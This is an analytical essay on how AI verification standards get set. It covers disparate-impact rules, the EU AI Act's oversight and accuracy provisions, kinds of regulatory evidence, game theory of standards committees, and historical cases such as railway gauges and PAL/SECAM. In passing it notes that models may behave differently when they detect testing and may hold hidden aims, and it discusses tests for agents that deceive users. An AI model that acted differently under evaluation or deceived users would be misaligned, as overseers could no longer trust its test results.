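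The guidelines may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued on June 9, calls them unconstitutional. It argues that holding employers liable for unequal results, whatever their likely intent, pushes them to hire by race. Under the opinion, statistics could still serve as one piece of evidence that an employer meant to discriminate. The opinion also objects to the paperwork needed to defend a test, including 34 "essential" items for one type of study.

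The opinion does not have the force of law, so workers can still sue over unequal results, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office dropped the guidelines from its own hiring rules on July 31. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to act in November, effective January 2027, but the agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep checking their tests for adverse impact in the meantime.

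The Justice Department's opinion never discusses the four-fifths figure. The dispute is over whether unequal results should count as discrimination at all, so a better statistical test would not resolve it. The agencies could settle on a number in 1978 because they had the authority and broadly agreed on what the law was for. The present administration does not share that view, so the number is losing its force.

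### Accuracy and human oversight

Some conflicts that look political are partly factual. For example, the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight (Article 14) and accuracy (Article 15) are in tension, and an empirical trial can show how much this matters.

Suppose a complex dosing model makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 recommendations. Doctors cannot follow its reasoning and catch only 10% of the mistakes, so 180 reach patients. A simple formula makes 300 mistakes, but doctors understand it and catch half, so only 150 reach patients and the less accurate tool is safer. If doctors are tired and catch only a third of the formula's mistakes, 200 reach patients and the complex model is safer. The two are equally safe when doctors catch 40% of the formula's mistakes. A trial comparing the two would also have to count the times doctors wrongly overrule a correct recommendation. In the first case,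 30 fewer mistakes reach patients with the formula, so 30 extra wrong overrulings would cancel its advantage.

Cofone's complaint that engineers and lawyers lack shared terms applies here, because "accuracy" could mean the accuracy of the model alone or of the decisions doctors make with it. If a standard defined it as the accuracy of the doctors' decisions, researchers could use measurements to address much of the conflict between the two articles.

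The rest of the conflict would remain, because Article 14 also protects people's fundamental rights. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official who understands the decision and can reverse it, even if officials make slightly more mistakes than the software. A trial can show roughly how many more mistakes officials would make, but legislators have to decide how many are worth accepting.

### Which evidence should count

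People who want safe AI also disagree about what evidence should persuade a regulator. The candidates include tests of a system's behaviour, inspection of its internal workings, formal proof, and records of what happened when people used it.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that authorising an AI system should not have to wait until someone can explain how it works inside. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains produce each decision, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want AI to face similar checks, with a separate authorisation for each use.

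They also cite evidence that understanding a model's internals does not necessarily make the model safe. In one clinical study, researchers found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well they could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how well the model's answers reflected it. An inspector who found the information might wrongly conclude that the model would warn the patient.

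Konrad and colleagues propose six requirements:

- a defined area of use;
- a reliable way to check outputs;
- monitoring after release;
- a named party who is responsible;
- a way for affected people to appeal;
- a procedure for withdrawing the system.

Each requirement scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six. A system that meets five of them therefore scores zero and cannot go into use, although its average would be 83%.

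Under the rule, a company cannot use a good test result to make up for the lack of an appeal process. For instance, New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Konrad and colleagues say the audit gives a rejected applicant no meaningful way to challenge the decision. The rule seems right for hiring, where an appeal is easy to provide. It is harder to defend where nobody can reliably check the output and the human alternative is worse. The rule would still forbid the AI to act alone there, though the AI could advise a person who remained responsible.

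The monitoring requirement could affect many devices. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US, or 9%, had documents that included a prospective study of how the device performed after release. They say this gap would block authorisation under their rule. Someone would also have to decide whether a monitoring plan is documented well enough, so the scores of 0 and 1 are less objective than they look.

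In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind gives reasons to want more than good results, though he is not responding to Konrad and colleagues or proposing a rule for regulators. He contrasts today's AI with technologies whose reliability comes from "principled understanding". The theory of gravity that describes a falling stone also describes the Moon's orbit, so engineers can use it for a rocket that nobody has flown. AI researchers have few theories that apply so broadly. Their predictions usually hold only in settings close to those they have tested, and even a different implementation of the same learning method can change the results considerably.

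This matters most when a system is used in conditions unlike those it was tested in. Three thousand clean results from adult patients are weak evidence that a dosing tool is safe for newborns. Surgeons are an imperfect comparison for the same reason. An examiner who has watched a surgeon perform one operation can draw on long experience of how human skill carries over to similar operations, whereas AI can do well on one task and badly on the next. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which consultants using AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond the AI's abilities. They propose authorising only tested uses, which works if users stay within those limits.

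Models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to find hidden aims. They object to making inspection decisive for every use, so they are closer to its supporters than their paper's title suggests.

Choosing the evidence also affects which companies can comply.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Who can supply it most easily |
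|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | How often the system fails on the chosen cases | Results may not carry over to different cases | Almost any developer with a working system |
| Inspection of internals | Why a system fails, and perhaps hidden aims | Information inside a model may not affect its output | Labs with their own specialists |
| Formal proof | That the specification holds in every case it covers | The specification may be incomplete | Makers of narrowly defined software |
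| Records of use | What happened to real people | They come too late for the first people harmed | Companies that already have many customers |

A regulator that required two years of records before a release would keep new companies out of the market. If it required inspection by outsiders, a lab that keeps its model secret would be affected much more than a lab that publishes its model. A committee member can therefore support the kind of evidence that suits their employer and still give an honest scientific reason for it.

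People disagree less once they specify the use and the failure they fear. For a tool that sorts invoices, tests and records should be enough, because mistakes are common enough to count and easy to reverse. For a model that might help someone make a virus, waiting for a record of failures would defeat the purpose of verification. Regulators would need hard behavioural tests, whatever evidence inspection can add, and proofs about the parts of the safeguards that engineers can specify exactly.

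### Which criteria come close to neutral

A criterion is close to neutral if people with opposite interests would accept the result once they had seen the method. ProPublica and Northpointe could agree on how many defendants COMPAS had flagged and how many of them reoffended. People can also agree on whether a proof is valid, whether a quotation appears in the source, whether a developer saw the test questions in advance, and whether two laboratories get the same score from the same model. Standards committees are well suited to writing rules for all of these.

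Even here some choices remain, such as the confidence level. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean tests at 95% confidence and about 4,600 at 99%. No statistical rule determines which level to use, and the higher one costs small companies proportionally more. But a committee can reasonably settle a difference of this size if it publishes the level and its reasons.

The choice of test cases is not fully neutral, because it can determine whether a tool passes. Suppose the dosing tool gets 1% of ordinary patients wrong and 5% of patients with kidney disease. If kidney patients make up 10% of the test cases, the overall error rate is 1.4%. If they make up 30%, it is 2.2%. If the maximum allowed error rate is 2%, the tool passes with the first mix and fails with the second. Matching the mix to a hospital's own patients is a sensible technical rule, but good results for the majority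 can then hide bad ones for a minority. Someone still has to decide whether the minority should have its own limit.

The least neutral parts of verification criteria are the choices about which property to verify, how to balance different groups, how many failures to accept, and who has to prove the case when the evidence is unclear. More data can inform these choices, but two people with the same data can still disagree because they would bear different losses. Who sets the criteria matters most for these choices, and it should be someone the people affected can hold to account.

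Experts are still essential to these choices. For the fraud tool, they could publish a table like the one above, showing how many innocent people each option would accuse and how many guilty people it would miss. A legislature or an agency could then choose a row. The experts could still influence the outcome by leaving out an option, so outsiders should be able to propose others and check the figures.

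Measurement also requires data, and governments decide which data to collect. Weinberg (2026) reports in *News & Commentary* that in November 2026 the EEOC stopped requiring federal agencies to report workforce data by race, national origin and sex. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said that the government should not rely on group outcomes to treat workers differently. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, accused the majority of a "see no evil, hear no evil" approach. Without such records, nobody can calculate whether an agency's hiring software meets the four-fifths rule or any other standard that compares groups.

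## Why parties that all want a standard still fail to agree

Companies can agree on the facts, all want a common standard, and still go years without one. Standards bodies usually work by consensus, so any important participant can delay a draft, and companies have reason to do so when one version would earn them more than another. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites a 1991 report by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, that put its average development time at 87 months. At their present pace, AI labs would release about 14 generations of models in that time.

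### Two labs and two tests

Economists describe this problem with a game called the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) applies the game to technical standards, and the game also fits AI testing.

Suppose two labs want a common test for whether an AI agent deceives its users. Lab A has built tools that read the agent's written reasoning, and Lab B has built tools that log and compare its actions. Each wants the test to use its own method. A common test would let customers compare the two labs' results, so it is worth 10 to the lab whose method it uses and 6 to the other. If each lab uses its own test, each gets 3. In the table, Lab A's payoff comes first.

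| | Lab B uses test A | Lab B uses test B |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A uses test A** | 10, 6 | 3, 3 |
| **Lab A uses test B** | 0, 0 | 6, 10 |

The game has two stable outcomes, or pure equilibria: both labs use test A, or both use test B. In either one, a lab that switched alone would be worse off. For example, when both use test A, Lab B gets 6, but it would get only 3 if it switched to test B alone. But the game doesn't determine which outcome the labs will reach.

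If the labs must choose at the same time without talking, there is also an equilibrium in which each insists on its own test with probability 10/13. Both then insist 59% of the time, and they share a test only 36% of the time. Each lab gets about 4.6 on average, less than the 6 it would get if both used its rival's test.

The gap between 10 and 6 can have several causes. A lab whose tools already work can start selling certified products while its rival is still rebuilding its own tools. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) cite a participant in one standards dispute who described opponents as asking, "Why should I endorse something that you're ready to ship". A lab may also own patents on the method, or have thousands of customers whose systems depend on it. Some companies join a committee mainly to limit what it standardises. The networking start-up Ember allegedly joined several standards bodies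 to keep new standards away from its core technology.

### How long they hold out

Labs can talk, but each may only use the time to wait for the other to give in. Suppose the payoffs from a common test are still 10 and 6, and each year without one reduces each lab's payoff by 1.

If a lab knew when its rival would concede, it would either wait until then or, if the wait was too long, concede immediately. So in the symmetric equilibrium, each lab concedes at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer.

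Let λ be the rate at which Lab B concedes. If Lab A waits for a short time dt, it pays 1 × dt. There is a chance of λ × dt that Lab B concedes in that time, and Lab A then gets 10 instead of 6, a gain of 4. Lab A is indifferent when

λ × 4 × dt = 1 × dt, so λ = 1/4 a year.

By the same reasoning, Lab A also concedes at a rate of 1/4 a year. Together, the two labs' rates give a first concession at a rate of 1/2 a year, so the expected delay is 2 years. In general, the expected delay is the gap divided by twice the amount each lab loses per year of delay. If the winner got 12 and the loser 4, the gap would be 8, each lab would concede at a rate of 1/8 a year, and the expected delay would be 4 years.

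On average, the labs together lose as much by waiting as one of them gains by winning. In the first case, each of the two labs loses 1 a year for an average of two years, for a total of 4, which equals the gap between winning and conceding. Each therefore ends up with 6 on average, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. A coin toss would have given each an expected 8.

Lowering each lab's yearly loss from delay does not help either. If that loss were only 0.5, the expected delay would double to 4 years and the total loss would be the same.

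The calculation assumes two identical labs that know each other's payoffs, a constant cost of delay, and prizes that keep their value however long the talks last. It also assumes that the labs can't compromise or pay each other, and that nobody else can impose a decision. In other equilibria, one lab never gives in and the other, expecting this, concedes at once. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) suggest that everyone may once have expected to follow IBM in computing and AT&T in telephones. No AI lab has that position now.

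Competitors pay each other to accept a standard less often than one might expect, because such payments may break antitrust law and could encourage companies to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to drop them. Compromise is easier. A contest between two designs for 56K modems ended when the final standard combined parts of both. Two labs that prefer different tests could similarly agree to require both, but this would double the work for every other developer, including those too small to have had a say.

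### Committees, markets and coin tosses

Without a committee, each lab could publish its test, sign up customers and hope that its rival follows. This is usually quicker than working through a committee, but both labs may commit to their own tests at once, which would split the market. If each lab has a 20% chance of committing in any month, the first commitment will come in about three months on average, but there is an 11% chance that both labs will commit in the same month.

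In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) used a simple model to compare setting a standard by committee with leaving it to the market. They found that a committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and does better overall even after counting the value of speed. A mixture, in which committee members can also commit to a design on their own, does better still, since one member may end a deadlock by committing. Labs that use and publish their own tests while a committee meets are already close to this arrangement.

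In a symmetric version of their model, choosing a standard at random straight away works better than using the committee. That seems right for two report formats that work equally well, but a random choice seems a poor way to decide between a good test and a bad one. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) therefore studied a waiting game in which each side privately knows the quality of its own proposal. The side with the better proposal holds out longer because it has more to gain, so its proposal wins.

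Whether the improvement is worth the delay depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Suppose each proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A coin toss gives an average quality of 0.50. Under Farrell and Simcoe's formula, the waiting game gives the equivalent of 0.53 after accounting for delay if the winner gets twice the loser's share, but only 0.46 if the winner gets three times as much. So a long fight can be worse than a coin toss even when it picks the better test.

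The result also depends on parties holding out because of the quality of their proposals. Small companies are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so holding out may favour large companies' proposals. A start-up that needs a certificate to make its first sale to a hospital can't wait as long as Google.

Farrell and Simcoe's remedy is a neutral party who breaks the deadlock after a period of waiting, even if that party can't tell which proposal is better. They describe three forms this could take, and AI policy has a candidate for each:

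- A government can set a deadline and then choose for itself, as the European Commission can with common specifications.
- Neutral members can hold the deciding votes, as independent experts would on the board that Hassabis proposes.
- A large customer can adopt one version and bring the market with it, as US federal agencies might through their purchasing.

### Commercial interests at the Internet's standards body

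The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that keep the Internet running. In the early 1990s, many of its members were academics and government researchers. As the Internet became commercial, the share of participants from private companies rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. Proposals that became standards took an average of 490 days if they were first submitted in 1993 and 1,002 days if they were first submitted in 2001.

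In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Simcoe tried to measure how much of the slowdown came from commercial conflict. For each working group, he calculated a "suit-to-beard" measure, the percentage of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net. A high percentage suggests that the group's work affects products that companies are selling or about to sell.

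Delays could also have grown because the technology became more complicated or the reviewers busier. To allow for this, Simcoe compared 773 standards with 393 documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse, such as experimental ideas and advice on using a standard. These documents go through the same process, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them.

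Each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the unendorsed documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies an added delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months. The study's other methods gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days a point, or between four months and a year in total. The effect was largest for standards closest to the applications people use, where companies were inventing most quickly.

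This is good evidence that commercial stakes slow a committee down, but it does not show that all the extra time was wasted. Companies may take more care over a standard their customers will depend on than over an unendorsed document. Simcoe's model also allows for useful delay, because proposals can improve while the members argue.

In Simcoe's main comparison, proposals with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer, though the difference was smaller and less certain when he compared documents within the same group. He thinks these authors had less to offer in return for support because they could not license patents or trade a concession on one standard for help with another. Consumer and civil-rights groups on an AI committee would have the same difficulty.

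Companies fought over the IETF's standards even though they are voluntary. AI standards that determine who may sell a model would probably cause longer fights, especially in a body made up almost entirely of frontier labs.

### Choosing a friendly forum

A company that dislikes one committee can take its proposal to another. The Blu-ray and HD DVD camps, which backed rival high-definition video discs, each set up their own forum. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how a company makes this choice. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse a proposal, but its endorsement persuades more users.

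*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) sets out a version of the model in which users adopt a standard if they expect a + b + c to be at least zero. Here a is the proposal's known strength, b is its hidden quality, which the certifier can discover, and c is the value of any concessions, such as cheaper licences.

Suppose a proposal's hidden quality, b, is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. A strong proposal with a = −2 needs an endorsement that leads users to expect b to be at least 2. A certifier that endorses every proposal with b above −6 is strict enough, because the average b among those proposals is 2. The strong proposal therefore has an 80% chance of passing. A weak proposal with a = −7 needs a certifier that endorses only proposals with b above 4, so it has a 30% chance. If its owner offers concessions worth 2, the certifier can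 lower that threshold to 0, and the chance rises to 50%.

Companies with strong proposals can choose lenient standards bodies and concede little, while companies with weaker proposals have to accept a tougher body or concede more. Chiao and colleagues examined nearly 60 standards bodies and found, as they expected, that those friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them. The link was stronger in fields with many rival bodies.

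In this model of forum shopping, users' scepticism limits how lenient a forum can be. That limit is weak for tests of catastrophic risk, because most of the people in danger are not the AI developer's customers. Forum shopping is therefore more dangerous for these tests than for most technical standards.

International committees also favour participants who are well organised at home. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli find that people gain most when they bring information in time and present a single position. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they describe surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews, and report that American and European interests often conflict but governments play little part in these conflicts. One private body often dominates its field, so a party that loses there can lose worldwide.

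For product standards, this has tended to favour Europe, where companies work through a single national body in each country. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which makes it harder for American companies to follow an international draft and agree on a position early. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could help the largest American labs present a single position. It would do less for Cohere or an open-source developer, whose objections might never reach the international committee.

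### Costs, secrets and next year's tests

The two labs in the example both gain from any common test, but a small company may not. Suppose a testing programme costs $2 million a year. That is 0.01% of annual sales for a lab that sells $20 billion, and 20% for a start-up that sells $10 million. If a common test brings in less than $2 million in new business for the start-up, the start-up would rather have no standard and has reason to keep objecting. The large lab may prefer an expensive test because it keeps competitors out.

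Even attending meetings costs money. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) cite an estimate that a medium or large company spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins. In 2003, Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who work on AI governance, recommend keeping the cost of following AI safety standards low, for instance by publishing practical guides. This would help companies comply with the standards, but it would not get them onto the committees that write them.

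Secrecy makes it harder for committee members to judge each other's proposals. Companies told Chiao and colleagues that they disliked disclosing even patents that were already public, because pointing out the relevant ones revealed their strategy. An AI lab has more to hide, because showing that its deception test works may require revealing how it trains its models or which attacks defeat them. If it refuses, its rivals have only its word that the test is good, and they know it wants the test adopted. A neutral laboratory could run each lab's test on every lab's models and publish only the scores, so the committee could compare the tests without seeing the models.

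Uncertainty about the future can delay agreement or make it easier. Labs may put off agreement because a test of today's agents could be useless next year. But if they don't yet know whose methods a future test will favour, they have less reason to fight over how to choose it. Farrell and Simcoe find that companies often prefer a tie-breaking rule before they learn how good their own proposals are, and that once they know, those with good proposals like it less. Labs should therefore agree on who breaks a deadlock before they have competing tests.

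### When companies would rather have no standard

These models come mostly from compatibility standards, which companies largely follow without outside enforcement because a company that makes a plug of the wrong shape loses its customers. But skipping a safety test in secret saves a company money, and its customers may never find out.

In a second game, two labs each decide whether to run an expensive safety test. If both run it, each gets 6. If neither does, each gets 4. If only one does, that lab gets 2, because it releases its model late, and the other gets 8.

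| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Lab A skips** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each lab does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is harder to solve than the first game. The labs may agree on the test quickly and then both evade it. Inspections and penalties could help with that, but a tie-breaking vote would not. Simcoe similarly says that in settings other than compatibility, the main problem may be compliance after the agreement.

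In the waiting game, the labs concede because waiting costs them money. But if a safety standard would cost a lab more than it gains, each year of talks saves it money, and the lab can keep raising objections indefinitely. Delay harms the people exposed to an unsafe model, but they take no part in the talks, so their losses do not make anyone concede sooner.

A government can shorten the delay by making it more costly for the labs. In the first example, the gap was 4 and delay cost each lab 1 a year. If labs could not sell to the government until they agreed on a common test, and this raised the cost of delay to 4 a year, the expected delay would fall from two years to six months. Postponing a legal duty until the standard is ready lowers the cost of delay and so prolongs it.

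Most verification standards contain parts of both games. Labs gain from using the same definitions, file formats and methods of reporting scores, and few would cheat on those once their customers expected them. The pass mark and the amount of testing impose burdens that a lab would like its rivals to bear. A committee could quickly publish the parts that labs gain from sharing, before its members settle the pass mark and the amount of testing. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) note that standards bodies often escape deadlock with such partial standards, but this one would leave out the part that protects the public.

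### Agreeing too early or too late

Starting early reduces conflict because companies have not yet built products around rival designs. But it does not guarantee timely agreement. JTC 21 began its AI standards before the law was final and still missed its deadlines. Early committees also know less about which dangers matter, so they may choose a test for one that turns out to be minor. And because companies contribute little to a standard before they see a market for it, the work depends on universities and government laboratories.

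A bad early choice can then be hard to undo. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) showed that an industry can be stuck with an inferior standard when companies are unsure what the others want. Suppose a better safety test appears. A lab gains 2 by switching if the others follow, but loses 3 if it switches alone, because customers can no longer compare its scores. It will switch only if it thinks the others are more than 60% likely to follow, so every lab might prefer the new test and still keep the old one. In Farrell and Saloner's model, this doesn't happen if the companies have identical preferences and know it, so even a public vote on whether to switch could help.

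Waiting has the opposite risk. Each lab trains staff, builds tools and signs contracts around its own test, so every year it would lose more by switching to someone else's. The industry may then stay split between incompatible tests for decades, as happened with railway gauges and colour television systems.

Expiry dates can lower the stakes. If winning is worth 1 a year more than losing, a standard that lasts five years creates a gap of 5, and the waiting formula gives an expected delay of two and a half years when each year of delay loses a lab 1. A standard that lasts one year creates a gap of 1 and an expected delay of six months. But the labs would have to negotiate again every year, and five six-month delays add up to the same two and a half years. Expiry dates therefore help only if the old version stays in force during each round of talks, so that buyers always have a standard to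 use. Even then, the lab that the old version favours has a reason to stall, so the committee needs a deadline after which somebody neutral decides.

O'Keefe and colleagues recommend building the institutions before the technical solutions exist, because a capable standards body takes years to set up. For AI, this seems better than locking in the tests now or waiting until the science is mature. Labs and governments could agree now on common terms, what records to keep, secure access for testers and who breaks a tie, because these would all be useful whichever dangers turn out to matter. They could plan to replace the tests themselves often.

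## Past standards that split and past standards that held

Railway gauges and colour television show how industries deal with products that do not work together. Railway companies that lay their rails at different widths cannot run each other's trains, but engineers have often found ways around this, such as a hoist that changes the wheels under a wagon. Financial reporting, computer security and cryptography are closer to AI, because the people involved had to decide whose checks to believe. Security agencies that distrust each other's laboratories, for example, cannot rely on each other's test results, and engineers cannot solve that problem with equipment.

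### Britain's two railway gauges

George Stephenson laid the rails of England's first modern railways about 4 feet 8½ inches apart, close to the width he knew from coal lines near Newcastle, and most other builders copied him. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who built the Great Western Railway west of London, chose 7 feet because he wanted faster and steadier trains. Puffert (2001) writes in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* that Brunel expected his lines to form a separate district that would exchange little traffic with other railways.

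The two networks met at Gloucester, where porters had to move all the luggage and freight from one train to another. In July 1845 the government appointed commissioners to investigate. In their report, reproduced in The Spectator's *Uniformity of Gauge*, they called the break of gauge "a very serious evil". Coal broke when workers moved it, thieves could steal from uncovered wagons, and cattle resisted boarding a second wagon after one rail journey. The transfer might also delay an army on its way to meet an invasion.

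The commissioners examined several adapters and rejected them all. Wheels that slid along the axle could fit both gauges, but a goods train might have a hundred wagons, and one hasty mistake at night could derail it. Loose boxes that workers could move between trucks had usually failed in trials with coal, although the same idea succeeded a century later as the shipping container. Extra rails would let both kinds of train use a line, but laying two of them would probably cost as much as converting the line.

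Brunel opposed a single gauge. He told the commissioners that competition between the two gauges had given Britain its express trains, much as Hadfield and Clark expect competition between verifiers to produce better tests. The commissioners accepted that his engines were more powerful, but the average Great Western passenger train carried only about 47 people and rarely needed the power. They recommended the narrow gauge, which already had 1,901 miles of line, compared with 274 miles of broad gauge.

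The Spectator's *Railway Gauges* reported an estimate of £1,080,000 for converting the broad-gauge lines, and predicted that savings at the junctions would cover the cost within a few years. But nobody would pay. The Board of Trade, the government department responsible, did not want to charge taxpayers. It thought it unfair to charge the broad-gauge companies, because Parliament had authorised their lines, and even more unfair to charge the other railways. The Board wrote in its minute, in The Spectator's *Parliamentary Paper*, that it could suggest no other "equitable or practicable means".

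Parliament's Gauge Act of August 1846 set a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches for new passenger railways in Great Britain, with a penalty of £10 a mile for each day a company broke the rule. But the Irish Statute Book's text of the *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846* leaves existing lines alone and exempts any railway whose own Act specifies a gauge. The Great Western therefore kept its broad gauge, used three-rail track on routes that needed both gauges, and began converting only in 1868. Workers converted the last stretch over a weekend in May 1892. Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn't standardise Britain's railway* (2021) notes that the conversion happened without compensation.

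Parliament had the legal power to end the split and a clear technical recommendation, but it had no acceptable way to divide the cost, and the split lasted another 46 years. If a regulator chose one AI lab's test, every developer whose tools fit a different test would likewise ask who should pay for the change.

### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

By the early 1880s, most railways in the southern United States still had a gauge of 5 feet, while nearly all the rest of the country had adopted Stephenson's gauge. No law required the southern companies to change. *Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways* describes how lines with valuable northern connections converted first. The Illinois Central converted 548 miles in July 1881, and the Mobile and Ohio converted another 493 in 1885. A company in the middle of the region could not convert alone without cutting itself off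 from its neighbours.

The main southern companies therefore decided to convert together. At a conference in February 1886, they chose the dates and a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the national standard for trains to run on both. On May 31 and June 1, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track.

*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) puts the total cost at $1.2 million or more, about $92 a mile. The British estimate of 1846 was about £3,900 a mile, some 200 times as much at the exchange rate of the time. The companies would have had to move Brunel's rails more than two feet and rebuild or replace his engines and carriages.

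The southern companies had adapters too. At each break of gauge, steam hoists lifted the cars so workers could swap the wheel sets. Cars on swapped wheels damaged the track, had to travel slowly and could tip over on curves. Converting cost one company about 1.6 times what its breaks of gauge had directly cost it each year, so it could recover the money in under 20 months.

The companies also ran a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which fixed freight rates. Gross argues that the cartel made conversion easier by giving managers a place to coordinate and by letting the railways keep the savings. On the shorter routes he studied, the railways' share of freight rose from 40% to 56%, with the gain taken from steamships. The cartel's prices hardly changed, and Gross found no sign that the conversion increased total freight.

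The South might have converted without a cartel, since other regions had done so through mergers and payments between companies. In 1866, for instance, two American railways paid a substantial share of the cost of a third rail across southern Ontario. But the South's conversion shows that competitors can agree on a standard quickly when they expect to keep the gains. It also supports critics who worry about what else AI labs might agree on once they meet to write tests, since the southern railways coordinated through a cartel of the kind Congress outlawed in 1890.

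### Colour television at Oslo

The American colour television system, NTSC, dates from 1953. It carries colour in the phase of a wave (the timing of its peaks), and a disturbance during transmission can shift the phase and change the hue. Tekkiepix explains how two European systems dealt with this. West Germany's PAL reverses the phase on alternate lines so that errors cancel out. France's SECAM sends only one of the two colour signals on each line, and the receiver stores it to use with the other, which arrives on the next line.

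European countries tried to choose one colour television system through the CCIR, the radio committee of the UN's telecommunications agency. They failed in Vienna in 1965 and tried again in Oslo in the summer of 1966. Just before the Oslo meeting, Hood (1966) called agreement a "fragile hope" in *The Colour War*. The CCIR could recommend a system, but each government decided for itself.

*What Happened at Oslo?* (Haskett, 1967) draws on two American delegates' accounts of the talks. When the chairman asked which system each country preferred, the countries named four, including two versions of SECAM. The West Germans said they could change their position only after consulting five or ten agencies and committees, which would take nearly a year. France proposed that everyone stop work on rival systems and spend a year perfecting the newer version of SECAM. Under this plan, they would all have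 to adopt the older version if that failed.

George Brown, a delegate, called each country's choice "political, not technical". He had reason to dismiss objections to NTSC, because he was an executive at RCA, the American company that had done much to develop it. One objection was sound, because many European cables and microwave links distorted NTSC's colours, and broadcasters would have had to rebuild them. But PAL and SECAM were both designed to cope with such distortion, so this problem cannot explain why Europe divided between them.

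Money and diplomacy explain more of the split. Companies with patents wanted licence fees, and a separate system protected French manufacturers from imported sets. France also agreed with the Soviet Union to promote SECAM just before the Vienna conference, at a time when President de Gaulle wanted a foreign policy less dependent on Washington. Hansard (1965) records the minister responsible, Tony Benn, saying that the British delegation in Vienna would advocate NTSC, but by the Oslo meeting Britain supported PAL.

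Most of Western Europe adopted PAL, while France, the Soviet Union and most of its allies adopted SECAM. French manufacturers kept their home market but struggled to export. Broadcasters could use converters to show foreign programmes live, though the American delegates said the equipment was expensive and could make the picture less sharp. The split ended only when digital broadcasting replaced both systems. France switched off its last analogue transmitters in 2011, 45 years after the Oslo meeting.

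### Accounting rules that almost merged

The German carmaker Daimler-Benz reported a profit of 615 million marks for 1993 under German accounting rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion marks under American ones. Its investors depended on accounting rules and an auditor, much as AI users might depend on a standard and a verifier.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for American companies. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), in London, writes the international rules, known as IFRS, which in 2002 the EU was about to require for listed groups. The two boards met in Norwalk, Connecticut, that September and promised to make their standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable", according to FASB and IASB's *Memorandum of Understanding "The Norwalk Agreement"* (2002). Journal of Accountancy explains that a company following the US rules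 would then automatically comply with the international ones, though the two sets of rules would not have to be identical.

The boards did agree on some subjects. In 2014 they issued nearly identical standards on when a company may count a sale as revenue. But they spent years trying to agree on how to account for bad loans and failed. Suppose a bank makes $100 million in five-year loans and expects to lose $1 million from borrowers who default in the first year and $5 million over the whole five years.

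- Under the international rule, the bank sets aside $1 million at the start, and more if the borrowers become much riskier.
- Under the US rule, it sets aside the full $5 million on the first day.

The US rule warns investors earlier. Supporters of the international rule reply that a bank has not lost $5 million on the day it makes a fairly priced loan, because it charges enough interest to cover the losses it expects. Both banks have the same loans and the same forecasts, so better data would not settle the argument. CFO (2014), a magazine for finance executives, reported that many people had concluded there can be no single correct way to account for a company's finances.

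Neither board could make companies use its rules. The SEC had to decide for American companies, and in July 2012 its staff published a paper that Journal of Accountancy says gave no recommendation on adopting IFRS. IFRS also bans a method of valuing inventory that lowers some American companies' taxes. Some critics doubted that foreign companies applied the rules properly. InsuranceNewsNet's *The Rise and Stall the U.S. GAAP and IFRS Convergence Movement* reports complaints about French companies that used IFRS "in name only". Compliance Week quotes an accountant at Deloitte who blamed the slow progress on the economy and the turnover of board members, including both chairmen. Any of these could have slowed the work, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

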